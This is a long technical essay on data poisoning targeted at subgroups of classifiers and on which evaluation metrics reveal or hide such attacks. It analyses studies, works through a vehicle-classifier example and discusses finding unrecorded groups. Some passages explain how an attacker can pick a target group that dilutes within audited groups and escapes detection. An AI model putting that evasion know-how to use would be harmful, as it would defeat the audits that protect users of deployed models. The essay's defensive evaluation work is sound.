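Their results on a set of network intrusion records show why the second column is needed. With an older defence called FLAME, raising the share of malicious participants from 5% to 25% reduced recall on the source class, the one under attack, from 85.3% to 54.9%, while the F1 score fell only from 0.977 to 0.974. GShield kept source-class recall at 83.7% with 25% malicious participants.

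F1 did fall under the attack on another dataset, of traffic from anonymity networks. FLAME's F1 dropped from 0.837 to 0.721, while source-class recall dropped from 36.2% to almost zero. So F1 can sometimes reveal the attack, but how much it changes depends partly on how it is averaged over the classes, which Sameera K. M. and colleagues do not explain.

These recall figures don't measure target damage because the clean baseline is again missing. Sameera K. M. and colleagues report the F1 score of a model trained without an attack, but not its recall on the source class. A recall of 36.2% under a weak attack could therefore mean heavy damage or a class that the model classified poorly even without the attack. Some of the results are also hard to explain by the attack. With one of the simpler defences, source-class recall on the anonymity data rose from 35.3% to 79.9% when the share of malicious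 participants doubled from 5% to 10%. The tables also contain at least one misprint, a recall of 887.77%. The broad contrast between a steady F1 and a falling recall appears in many rows, so it probably holds despite these problems, but small differences between defences may not.

### Which models and groups are easiest to attack

Large models are easier to damage than small ones. In the table of original results, the large model had higher clean accuracy than the small one on CIFAR-10, UTKFace and IMDB, but at least 1.9 times the target damage. Gupta and colleagues tested the pattern with 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments (classified as toxic or not) and photographs of celebrities. With two poisoned examples for each clean one, the largest model's target damage was 89% higher than the smallest model's on the census data, 45% higher on the comments and 22% higher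 on the photographs.

The likely reason is that larger models are more flexible. A simple model can only draw something like a straight line between two classes, so if an attacker flips the labels of one group, correctly labelled neighbours hold the line in place. A larger model can bend its boundary around the group, learning the wrong answer there while still classifying nearby points correctly. Gupta and colleagues showed this on artificial two-dimensional data, where the boundary of a linear model hardly moved and that of a neural network with two layers of 300 units moved a great deal.

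Group size also matters, at least for groups that people have defined by annotation. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks did little damage to their smallest groups, which lost about 4 points on average in the comments and 9 in the photographs. Attacks did heavy damage to large groups whatever the model. For groups of intermediate size, the damage could depend heavily on the model. On a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, the smallest language model lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82.

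Part of this pattern arises because the experiments scale the amount of poison with the size of the group. At the same nominal strength, the attacker flips about 209 labels in a group of 314 and about 3,700 in a group of 5,541. A model is more likely to learn the poison in the larger group because there is much more of it.

The immunity of small groups also seems to conflict with the results of Jagielski and colleagues, who severely damaged groups that made up less than 1% of the data. But their groups were clusters of items that a network already represents in similar ways, so the network easily extends the wrong label from some members to the others. The members of an annotated group may have little in common in the model's representation. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the census groups were the most vulnerable of all. Attributes such as gender are columns in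 the census table, while a model has to infer a celebrity's age from the picture. Small annotated groups are therefore not safe in general, since an attacker may choose one whose members the model represents in similar ways.

Rose and colleagues measured a group's vulnerability by looking for the smallest amount of poison that made the model misclassify at least half of the group. On this measure, neither the size of a group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted how easy it was to attack. In one artificial dataset, the clean model classified two groups of similar size perfectly, but one took twice as much poison as the other to reach that threshold.

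Attacks on a group needed less poisoned data when some model could get that group wrong and still fit everything else almost as well as the clean model does. Rose and colleagues searched for such models and compared their loss (the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise) on the clean data with the clean model's loss. The larger the gap, the more the correctly labelled data counteracted the poison, and the more poison the attacker needed. Rose and colleagues tested only linear models, so the finding may not carry over to neural networks. If it does, the groups that take the least poison to attack will tend to be those where the attack least reduces accuracy on the rest of the data, and an overall score will be least useful for those groups.

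Class-oriented attacks are no easier to predict, and they do not always do the most damage when they target two classes that the clean model already confuses. Tolpegin and colleagues found that the clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds. Yet with 40% malicious participants, recall fell by 73 points in the aeroplane attack and by 69.2 in the dog attack. Dog recall could not have fallen any further, which partly explains the difference, but dogs were not consistently the easier target with fewer malicious participants either.

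All these rankings depend on the attack used. For ten groups of faces and a small model, label flipping caused an average target damage of 8.4 points. When Jagielski and colleagues also adjusted the pixels of the poisoned images, using a method that estimates each training example's influence on the model, the same number of images caused 38.6 points of damage. The method took 5.4 hours per attack and was too slow for the large model. A group that loses only a few points to flipped labels may still be vulnerable to an attacker who spends more computing time, so its target damage is best read as a minimum.

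## Class recall, macro-averages and worst-group accuracy compared

Target damage describes one group, so an evaluator has to know which group to look at. Someone checking a new model usually doesn't suspect a particular group, so they start from a summary metric, a formula that turns a confusion matrix or a list of group scores into one number. These metrics differ mainly in how much weight they give to a small group, and the truck attack shows how much this weighting matters.

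### The example's confusion matrix

Truck recall depends only on how many trucks the model got right, but several other metrics also depend on which wrong labels it gave. The table adds invented but plausible numbers for the clean vehicle classifier, without changing any recall.

| True class | Labelled car | Labelled bus | Labelled truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8,075 | 300 | 125 | 8,500 |
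| Bus | 150 | 1,020 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Truck | 45 | 15 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 8,270 | 1,335 | 395 | 10,000 |

The attack moves 225 trucks from the "truck" column to the "car" column, so the truck row becomes 270, 15 and 15. The other rows stay the same.

### Scores for one class

Recall, precision and F1 for a class are calculated from three counts. True positives (TP) are items in the class that the model labels correctly, false negatives (FN) are items in the class that it labels as something else, and false positives (FP) are items from other classes that it puts in this class.

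recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low. The attack cuts truck recall from 80% to 5%, truck precision from 60.8% to 8.8%, and truck F1 from 69.1% to 6.4%.

The recall of a class does not depend on how common the other classes are, but its precision does. The clean model labels only 155 of the 9,700 cars and buses as trucks, yet those 155 are 39% of everything it labels "truck". On a test set with equal numbers of each class, the same model would have a truck precision of about 95%. Developers who balance a test set to make attacks on rare classes more visible therefore can't expect its precision or F1 figures to hold on real traffic.

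### Averages over classes

With K classes, the two common macro-averages are:

balanced accuracy = (1/K) × (sum of the K recalls)

macro-F1 = (1/K) × (sum of the K F1 scores)

The same averaging works for any kind of group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of training methods, calls the mean of the group accuracies "adjusted accuracy".

*CARE* (2026) also uses the geometric mean of the recalls, which is the square root of their product for two classes and the cube root for three. This mean drops sharply when a model does well on only one class.

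Micro-F1 sums TP, FP and FN over all classes and then applies the F1 formula once. If every item has one true class and receives one label, each wrong answer is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class. Micro-F1 then equals accuracy, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) notes, so reporting both adds no information.

Weighted F1 averages the per-class F1 scores, weighting each by the class's share of the test set, as in *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), and it behaves much like accuracy. A paper that reports "F1" should therefore state which kind it means. The almost unchanged F1 in the network intrusion test by Sameera K. M. and colleagues could be a micro or weighted average, or a macro-average over many classes.

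The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the predicted labels track the true ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (n × c − Σ p × t) / √((n² − Σ p²) × (n² − Σ t²))

n is the number of items, c is the number of correct predictions, p is the number of times the model predicts a given class, t is the number of items truly in that class, and each Σ sums over the classes.

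### Scores for the worst groups

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the reported groups. If the groups are classes, this equals the lowest class recall. The mean of the M worst groups is the average of the M lowest accuracies, and the largest gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does not require dividing the test set into groups. The evaluator ranks the test items by loss and takes the mean loss over the worst fraction α. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, CVaR is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%, so it only puts accuracy on a different scale. The worst 10% of the vehicles include all 665 that the clean model got wrong, so CVaR is 66.5%, and after the attack it is 89.0%. With α at 5%, CVaR is 100% both before and after the attack.

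CVaR is more useful with a loss that measures how wrong the model was, such as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. Suppose the clean model gives the true class a probability of 30% for every vehicle it gets wrong, so each error has a loss of 1.20. The poisoned model gives "truck" a probability of only 1% for each of the 225 trucks it newly mislabels, which raises their loss to 4.61. The mean loss over the worst 3% of vehicles then rises from 1.20 to 3.76.

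CVaR is the mean loss of the worst α of the items, so it is also an upper limit on the mean loss of any group that makes up at least α of the test set, including groups nobody has defined. This limit is often too loose to help. The clean model's 665 errors could in principle all come from one undiscovered group of 665 vehicles, so if the loss just counts errors, the limit on the error rate for groups of 3% or more is 100% even before the attack.

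### How far the truck attack moves each metric

The last column gives the effect of a fall of d points in the accuracy of one class with test share β.

| Metric | Clean model | Poisoned model | Change | Effect of a fall of d points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, micro-F1 | 93.35% | 91.10% | −2.25 | β × d |
| Weighted F1 | 93.6% | 90.6% | −3.0 | Roughly in proportion to β |
| MCC | 0.765 | 0.660 | −0.105 | No simple rule; depends on class sizes |
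| Macro-F1 | 81.9% | 60.6% | −21.3 | The fall in the class's F1, divided by K, plus a little for the classes that gain false positives |
| CVaR, worst 10%, counting errors | 66.5% | 89.0% | +22.5 | β × d / α, until it reaches 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 86.7% | 61.7% | −25.0 | d / K |
| Mean of the two worst recalls | 82.5% | 45.0% | −37.5 | Up to d / M |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 86.4% | 34.3% | −52.1 | Depends on the ratio of new to old recall |
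| Worst-class recall | 80% | 5% | −75 | Up to d |
| Largest gap between recalls | 15 points | 90 points | +75 | Up to d |

If car recall also rises to 98%, accuracy doesn't reveal the attack at all, but balanced accuracy still falls to 62.7%, because a 3-point gain on 8,500 cars raises it only as much as a 3-point gain on 300 trucks would.

MCC calculated over all three classes reveals the attack poorly, although *SoftMCC* (2026) cites several papers that recommend MCC over accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy for two-class data in which one class is rare. If the vehicle classifier's answers are reduced to "truck" and "not truck", the attack lowers MCC from 0.687 to 0.045. With three classes, the many correct answers on cars and buses keep it from falling as far. An evaluator who prefers MCC can calculate it for each class against all the others.

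Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, gives an example with even more imbalance. Lee simulated user sessions on a language-model service and trained a detector to sort them into harmless use and eight kinds of abuse. About 98% of sessions were harmless. When the detector chose the most probable class, its macro-F1 was only 0.295. Lee then changed the rule for turning the probabilities into a decision, and macro-F1 rose to 0.489 with no loss of accuracy. Comparing the two versions by accuracy alone would not have shown this improvement.

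### Failures that these metrics miss

A macro-average is sensitive to failure in one small group only if there are few groups. With 1,000 classes, a fall in one class's recall from 80% to 5% lowers balanced accuracy by 0.075 points, and a fall from 100% to zero lowers it by only 0.1. If all the classes are the same size, balanced accuracy is the same as plain accuracy. The geometric mean of the recalls falls by about 0.3% of its value in the first case. In the second it drops to zero, but it would already have been zero if the clean model had zero recall on any other class. The number of classes does not affect how far worst-class recall can fall.

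Recall can also fail to reveal a problem in the class that receives the wrong labels. After the truck attack, recall for cars is still 95%, and precision for "car" falls only from 97.6% to 95.1% because there are so many real cars. If the attacker had made the model label those trucks as buses instead, bus recall would still be 85%, but bus precision would fall from 76.4% to 65.4%. An attack can do most of its harm by lowering precision. For example, if the poison makes the model label 255 more cars as trucks, 3% of all the cars, truck recall stays at 80%, car recall is 92%, and worst-class recall does not change. But truck precision falls from 60.8% to 36.9%, so nearly two thirds of the vehicles that the model calls trucks are something else, and a toll operator who charges trucks more would overcharge many drivers.

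Worst-group accuracy can't reveal damage to a group that remains better than the worst one. Suppose the vehicle classifier has a fourth class, motorbikes, with a recall of 40%, and an attack cuts truck recall from 80% to 45%. Worst-class recall stays at 40% and the largest gap stays at 55 points, but the mean of the two worst recalls falls from 60% to 42.5%. This may be common. The clean census classifier of Rose and colleagues already failed on more than a third of its groups, so an attacker could have ruined almost any other group without changing the minimum.

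Finally, an attack may spread its damage across the reported groups. Suppose two kinds of roadside camera each photograph half of every class, and poisoning lowers accuracy by 10 points on one camera's pictures. Every class then loses 5 points of recall. Worst-class recall falls from 80% to 75%, which is only 15 more errors among the 300 trucks, and the largest gap does not change. Overall accuracy also falls by 5 points, but that is 500 more errors, so it is the best indicator of trouble among the scores in the table. The evaluator would have to score the two cameras separately to find the cause.

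### When the metrics disagree

A change that improves one of these metrics often makes another worse. Suppose the developers retrain the clean vehicle classifier to favour trucks. It now recognises 270 of the 300 trucks, up from 240, but it also labels as trucks 255 cars that it used to classify correctly, so accuracy falls to 91.10%, the same as the poisoned model's. Worst-class recall rises from 80% to 85% (the buses are now the worst class) and balanced accuracy rises from 86.7% to 89.0%, but macro-F1 falls from 81.9% to 76.8%, MCC from 0.765 to 0.718, and truck precision from 60.8% to 39.7%. Whether this model is better than the old one depends on how harmful it is to miss a truck compared with labelling a car as a truck.

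Yang and colleagues looked for this kind of conflict in more than 10,000 models, trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, comments, chest X-rays and clinical notes. Nobody had poisoned the data, so all the failures on groups were accidental. Adjusted accuracy and balanced accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy. Worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class, tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose. Yang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off and warn that a model with high worst-group accuracy may have dangerously low precision in uses such as medical diagnosis.

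They suggest this happens because worst-group accuracy is essentially a recall score. Training methods that raise it often do so by making the model predict rare classes more readily, as in the retrained vehicle classifier, which increases false alarms. The tendency is strong, but "fundamental" may overstate it, because a model that has become better at telling the classes apart can improve on both measures. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds whatever the background. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 69.1% and worst-case precision was 60.7%. A method called LISA, which trains on blends of different examples, raised them to 88.7% and 79.5%.

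Yang and colleagues also say that calibration error conflicts with worst-group accuracy. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from the rate at which it is right, so lower is better. They report a negative correlation, which taken literally means that models with better worst-group accuracy were also better calibrated. The Waterbirds results fit that reading, since LISA reduced calibration error from 12.9 to 5.4. Unless their plots show the error on a reversed scale, this is not a conflict, and the finding about precision is more reliable.

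More recent work mostly supports the finding that accuracy-based scores agree. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that models with higher adjusted accuracy also tend to have higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups, and therefore sees no explicit trade-off among the three. This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because all three scores come from the same group accuracies and none measures precision.

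Scores that rise and fall together can still be far apart for a given model. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tests TabPFN, a model already trained to make predictions from tables of data, on simulated data with four groups. Two of the groups made up 90% of the training data, but all four were equally common in the test data. Mean group accuracy was about 66% and worst-group accuracy was about 31%, so the other three groups averaged about 78%.

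Worst-group accuracy has a similar weakness, because each group's accuracy is itself an average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested models on celebrity photographs, then changed the mix of pictures inside the smallest group. One method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its score dropped by about 34.7% after the change. A group's average could hide an attack on part of the group in the same way.

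### The case for a single number

Developers need a single number to rank models. Training usually produces many versions of a model, from different settings or stages of training, and a program has to choose one automatically. The choice of metric matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues used each metric to choose among versions of a model, with class labels but no group information. They then compared the worst-group accuracy of the chosen version with that of the best version available.

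| Metric used to choose the model | Worst-group accuracy lost, average over 12 datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 3.4 |
| Worst-class F1 | 4.5 |
| Macro-F1 | 5.6 |
| Overall accuracy | 10.2 |
| Calibration error | 17.9 |

On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, choosing by overall accuracy led to an average loss of 30.9 points, while choosing by worst-class accuracy led to an average loss of 0.4. Losses varied widely between models, but the top and bottom of the ranking are clear.

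Worst-group accuracy works less well for this purpose when there are many groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) redrew photographs in different visual styles and treated every combination of class and style as a group, which gave up to 144 groups from 12 classes and 12 styles. On some datasets, worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero while overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Most settings then had nearly the same score, so the search program had little basis for choosing between them.

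Mussard and colleagues chose settings by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups. For one training method on a dataset of textures, when there were at least 16 groups, this gave higher worst-group test accuracy than choosing by worst-group accuracy itself. With 64 groups, even plain accuracy was a slightly better guide than worst-group accuracy. They ran each configuration 50 times, but they were tuning models that had not been attacked, so the results do not show that the mean of three is the best score for finding an attack. An attack that ruins one group lowers that mean by only a third as much as it lowers worst-group accuracy.

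A single number also suits a release gate, a minimum score that a model must reach before its developers ship it. Setting the minimum before seeing any results makes a bad result harder to explain away. A minimum worst-class recall of 70% would have passed the clean vehicle classifier and stopped the poisoned one, although both have an accuracy above 90%.

### The case for a table

To investigate a worst-class recall of 5%, developers also need to know which class has that recall, such as trucks, and what the model now predicts instead, such as cars. They can't tell how any group's accuracy changed by comparing the minimums of the old and new models, since the worst group may not be the same in both.

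A single number can also improve when the model gets worse. If the clean classifier's recall on cars fell from 95% to 85%, the largest gap would shrink from 15 points to 5, although the model would make 850 more mistakes and no group would be better off. The developers could see this from the recalls, precisions and group sizes. They could also calculate any of the averages from those figures, but they could not recover the figures from an average.

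The metrics are easier to choose between when the evaluator starts from what they want to know:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Metric |
|---|---|
| How many mistakes will there be if real inputs resemble the test set? | Accuracy |
| How much of this class does the model miss? | Recall of the class |
| When the model gives this label, how often is it right? | Precision of the class |
| How well does the model do on an average class, whatever its size? | Balanced accuracy, or macro-F1 if false alarms matter too |
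| How closely do the predicted labels follow the true ones overall? | MCC |
| How bad is the model for the group it serves worst? | Worst-group accuracy |
| Does it serve several groups badly? | Mean of the M worst groups |
| How unequal are the groups? | Largest gap, read together with the accuracies themselves |
| How bad are the worst cases, if there are no group labels? | CVaR, with a loss that reflects the model's confidence |

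None of these measures the change in each group, which is what an attack on a group causes. An evaluator with a trusted reference model can score both models on the same items, subtract the scores group by group, and report the largest fall. This is 75 points for the truck attack and 35 points in the motorbike example, although the worst-class recall and the largest gap did not move there. Doing the same with precision would reveal the attack that labels cars as trucks. If the reference model is clean, the largest fall in accuracy is an estimate of the target damage for the worst-hit group. It is also the score most easily inflated by chance, because two extra mistakes in a group of ten items are a fall of 20 points.

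## Choosing the groups to report

Comparing a new model with a reference model group by group can reveal damage only to groups the evaluator has listed. The truck attack is easy to see in the vehicle classifier's scores because "truck" is one of its classes. If the attacker had picked vehicles photographed in heavy rain, no class's recall would have collapsed. Evaluators can take groups from the class labels, from attributes recorded with the data, from combinations of those attributes, or from an algorithm that looks for groups nobody has named.

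### Classes and recorded attributes

Class labels are the easiest source of groups, because every labelled test set has them and each item belongs to exactly one class. But one class can contain very different things. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) describes a model that detects lung cancer in scans. If aggressive cancers are rarer than the others, a learning algorithm may get its best average performance by concentrating its mistakes on them. Recall for "cancer" would fall only a little, although the model would be missing the patients who most need treatment.

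Recorded attributes are facts stored with each item, such as a patient's age, the make of the scanner or the sender of an email. The evaluator builds a group by selecting every item with a given value. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of factors that change how a tissue image looks, including the patient's ethnicity, the stage of the disease, the thickness of the slice, the stain and the scanner. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues advise developers to record as much as they can while collecting the data, because missing details are hard or impossible to recover later. The US Food and Drug Administration expects test sets for pathology software to allow separate scores by medical characteristics, demographics and scanning equipment.

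A gap between two recorded groups can have a cause that nobody recorded. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that did better for one sex than for the other. Rebalancing the data between the sexes did not help. Later work found that the X-rays of men and women differed in how often they showed ECG wires or chest drains (tubes that let air or fluid out of the chest), and that the model was using these objects as signs of disease. Once researchers balanced the test data for the objects, the model did equally well for both sexes. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that the abnormalities models missed were associated with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the tissue pattern. Race and breast density had no significant association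 with missed cases after the study adjusted for overlaps between the attributes. An evaluator who recorded only demographics would have the wrong groups in both cases, and an attacker could target X-rays with a chest drain as easily as X-rays of women.

### Intersections

A model can have equal scores on every single attribute and still fail on a combination of two. Suppose a bank tests a loan classifier on 1,000 applicants, 250 in each combination of sex and age:

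| Accuracy | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Women | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Both sexes | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A report by sex and by age would show 80% four times. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this pattern fairness gerrymandering in 2018.

The obvious remedy is to report combinations of attributes too, but their number grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 20 groups when taken singly, 180 when taken in pairs, and 59,048 if a group can be defined by any number of them. Using all ten at once gives 1,024 groups, so a test set of 10,000 items would have about ten in each. Auditors therefore drop the smallest groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools to cover combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but its implementing rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less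 than 2% of the data. An attacker can use such a rule to predict which groups will not be scored.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how often a fairness gain on one attribute comes with harm to an intersection of attributes. Using four prediction tasks from a large US census survey, Tomar compared an ordinary model with versions altered to be fairer, and scored groups defined by race, by sex and by both if they had at least 25 test items. In 31,154 cases, an altered model narrowed a gap between races or between sexes by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of those cases, either the same kind of gap widened by at least one point between intersections, or the accuracy of the worst intersection fell by at least half a point.

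That is less damning than it sounds. Tomar also compared pairs of ordinary models that differed only in random seed, and they "improved" on one attribute and got worse at the intersections 55.0% of the time.

| What Tomar counted | Rate | Rate between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections got worse, all methods | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| Same, leaving out threshold optimisation | 46.9% | 55.0% |
| Same, threshold optimisation only | 94.2% | 55.0% |
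| Same, threshold optimisation where accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary model's | 61.7% | 55.0% |
| Threshold optimisation changed which intersection was worst off | 73.4% | 58.4% |

Threshold optimisation gives each group its own cut-off for a positive prediction to equalise error rates. It accounts for all of the excess, and it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst intersection. Tomar concludes that it harmed everybody about equally. Among the 256 cases where it did little harm to accuracy, the 61.7% is indistinguishable from the rerun rate. The rerun baseline is generous because a new seed also changed which data the run sampled.

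The two models differed in which intersection was worst off 15 percentage points more often than reruns of the same model did, but even the reruns differed more than half the time. A report should therefore name the worst-off intersection and give both models' scores on it.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains unlabeled groups on which the model does much worse. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew attention to it in 2020 in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*. One of their examples was a model for finding collapsed lungs that did worse on X-rays without a chest drain. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on patients who had not yet been treated. Homeyer and colleagues write that such differences in performance can exceed 20% and occur mainly in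 rare groups, but also where the labels are poor or the distinguishing features are subtle.

Clustering can find candidates for these groups without annotation. Jagielski and colleagues did this in four steps, using k-means clustering in a network's internal representation.

1. Run every item through a trained network and write down the activations of one layer, usually one near the output. Each item becomes a list of numbers, and items that the network processes in similar ways get similar lists.
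2. Shorten the lists with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the items differ most. Jagielski and colleagues kept ten numbers per image on CIFAR-10.
3. Choose how many clusters to make and place that many centres among the points. Assign each item to its nearest centre, move each centre to the average of its items, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. Process the test items in the same way, assign each to its nearest centre, and score every cluster separately.

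This procedure does not use the model's mistakes, so a group on which the model fails may be split among several clusters or buried in a large one. Slice-discovery methods (a slice is a group) look for groups that are coherent and that the model performs badly on. Both conditions are necessary. Without coherence, a method could return the set of all items the model gets wrong, which has an accuracy of 0% but doesn't show what kinds of items the model fails on.

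*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used method of this kind. The method represents the items with a separate network trained on both images and text, which also makes it possible to describe a group in words. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a mix of groups. Items in the same group tend to have similar representations, and the model under test tends to behave similarly on them. The evaluator needs only the outputs of the model under test, so the method works on models available only through a commercial interface.

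In the simplified version by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, the score for placing an item in a group is:

size of the group × P(representation | group) × P(model's prediction | group)^γ

The algorithm adjusts the groups until the items fit them as well as possible, and γ sets how much the model's predictions count. With a higher γ, the groups differ more in accuracy, but past some point their members have little else in common. Bissoto and colleagues chose γ just below that point. The original Domino also uses the true labels, so trucks predicted to be cars, for example, tend to gather in one group. Bissoto and colleagues left the labels out so that hospitals could sort images from new patients who have no confirmed diagnosis, although measuring a group's accuracy still requires labels.

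One study sorted 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups and scored a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy was around 90% on most groups but below 60% on some. Dividing the same images by recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, did not reveal any groups with accuracy that low. The discovered groups did not match the patients' demographics.

In their most extreme result, the model was right on only 5% of a group of 738 skin lesions. This may be less alarming than it looks, because only 17 of the lesions were malignant and nearly all the errors were benign lesions that the model called malignant. The algorithm grouped the lesions partly by the model's prediction, with γ at 50, so it may simply have collected the ones that the model flagged as malignant. When almost all lesions are benign, the accuracy of such a group is close to the model's precision for "malignant",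 which an evaluator can calculate without clustering.

### How often the discovered groups are real

For ordinary data nobody knows, because there is no list of true hidden groups to check against. Researchers have tried three substitutes.

Researchers can test a method for finding groups by planting groups in the data and checking whether the method recovers them. Domino identified 36% of 1,235 such groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright lines, and linked each to the diagnosis. Their method found groups whose accuracy matched that of the hidden groups, but at least one group it returned matched nothing they had planted. That group may have reflected a real feature of the X-rays or nothing at all.

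A second approach compares the discovered groups with groups that people have already annotated. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores a method by how consistently the members of each discovered group belong to the same known failure group. The paper acknowledges that this may favour many small groups over a few large ones, but defends the preference because a small, uniform group can isolate one kind of failure inside a broad one. That is reasonable for detecting an attack, since finding part of the targeted group is enough to signal one. But that part may contain only the worst-hit members, so it is a poor basis for estimating the damage to the whole group. This approach also tests a method only on failures that people had already found.

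The third is to ask people. Johnson and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) showed discovered groups to users, asked them to describe what each had in common, and then checked whether the model really did badly on items fitting the description. Models that failed on a discovered group often did not fail on the complete set of examples of the same concept, as *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) summarises the finding. For example, the algorithm might pick out 20 pictures of trucks in the rain because the model misclassified them, and a user might conclude that the model fails on rainy trucks, when it does well on them in general.

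Discovered groups are therefore best treated as guesses to check. The evaluator writes down what the examples in a group seem to have in common, collects every matching example, preferably including new ones, and scores both the new model and the reference model on the full set. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find all the examples that fit a description.

### The attacker chooses after the evaluator

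Even a good list leaves a problem, which follows from three premises:

- The attacker chooses the group. Any filter function will do, including one that the evaluator would never think of.
- The evaluator's list is finite, and each group on it needs enough labelled test items to score.
- A target that cuts across the listed groups is diluted inside each of them, just as a small group is diluted in the overall average.

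If all three hold, good scores on every listed group do not rule out an attack.

The dilution follows from applying the averaging identity to each listed group. If the target makes up a share s of a listed group and accuracy on the target falls by d points, the group's accuracy falls by s × d points, provided nothing else changes. Suppose 3% of the pictures in each class (cars, buses and trucks) were taken in heavy rain, and the attack lowers accuracy on those pictures by 75 points. Recall then falls by 2.25 points in every class, the same as the drop in overall accuracy. Among the 300 trucks, that is about seven extra errors, which could be due to chance. Reporting by class therefore makes the attack no more visible, and neither would reporting by class and camera if rain is equally common on both cameras.

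An evaluator who investigates only falls of at least t points will miss the attack as long as the target makes up less than t / d of every listed group. If t is 5 and d is 75, the target can be up to 6.7% of each group. Adding a group to the list helps only if the target is over-represented in it, and adding many groups raises the number of false alarms.

The first premise is the weakest, because attackers care which group they damage. Ransomware gangs, for example, want their own files to get past detection. Jagielski and colleagues imagine someone who wants self-driving cars to misread street signs and uses clustering to find the signs that are easiest to attack. An evaluator can likewise ask who would gain from a failure, and on which inputs. This gives a much shorter list than all possible groups, and it will include some that are missing from the metadata. It will not protect against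 attackers whose motives nobody guessed, or against accidental failures.

### Whether the cheapest targets are easy to find

The attacker's choice may also be narrower than the argument supposes. Jagielski and colleagues warn that an attacker who wants low collateral damage needs a group that separates cleanly from the rest of the data. If a group is separate in the model's representation, the evaluator should be able to find it by clustering in that representation, just as the attacker can. The groups most at risk would then be the easiest to discover.

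Their figures partly support this. On CIFAR-10, clusters from the network's last layer lost 14 points more than clusters from raw pixels (32.7 against 18.7), and clusters from the first layer already accounted for 10.3 of those points. They report that the damage rises steadily from layer to layer, but the figure for the worst five dips slightly at the third. They also tried Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack, on sets of 30 images from one class. The model misclassified 13.4% of the images when they came from a single cluster and 7.2% when they were chosen at random from the class. So grouping by class alone would understate how vulnerable these clusters are.

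A developer evaluating its own network has an advantage over an outside attacker, who may not have access to it. The attack on the large CIFAR-10 model did only about a quarter as much damage when the clusters came from a different network.

Attacks on groups defined by recorded attributes also worked, though on the census data they did about half the damage of attacks on clusters. An attacker with a particular victim in mind may accept that or use more poison. Clusters also have arbitrary boundaries. If the target makes up only a tenth of a cluster, the damage is diluted in that cluster's score, and dividing the data into smaller clusters leaves too few test items in each.

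Clustering items only by the suspect network's representations is also unreliable. If poisoning has trained the network to classify trucks as cars, its last layer may place trucks among the cars, and the clusters would then hide the attacked group. The evaluator can avoid this by clustering the same items in a trusted reference model, or in a separate network as Domino does, and then comparing the suspect and reference models' scores on those clusters.

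### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no learning algorithm can defend itself against attacks on groups. The theorem concerns an idealised learner like the one in Gupta and colleagues' proof, which gives every member of a group the group's most common training label. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The data consist of k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each item belongs to.
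- There are two classes.
- The learner is "locally dependent", meaning that it decides a group's label only from the training labels in that group.

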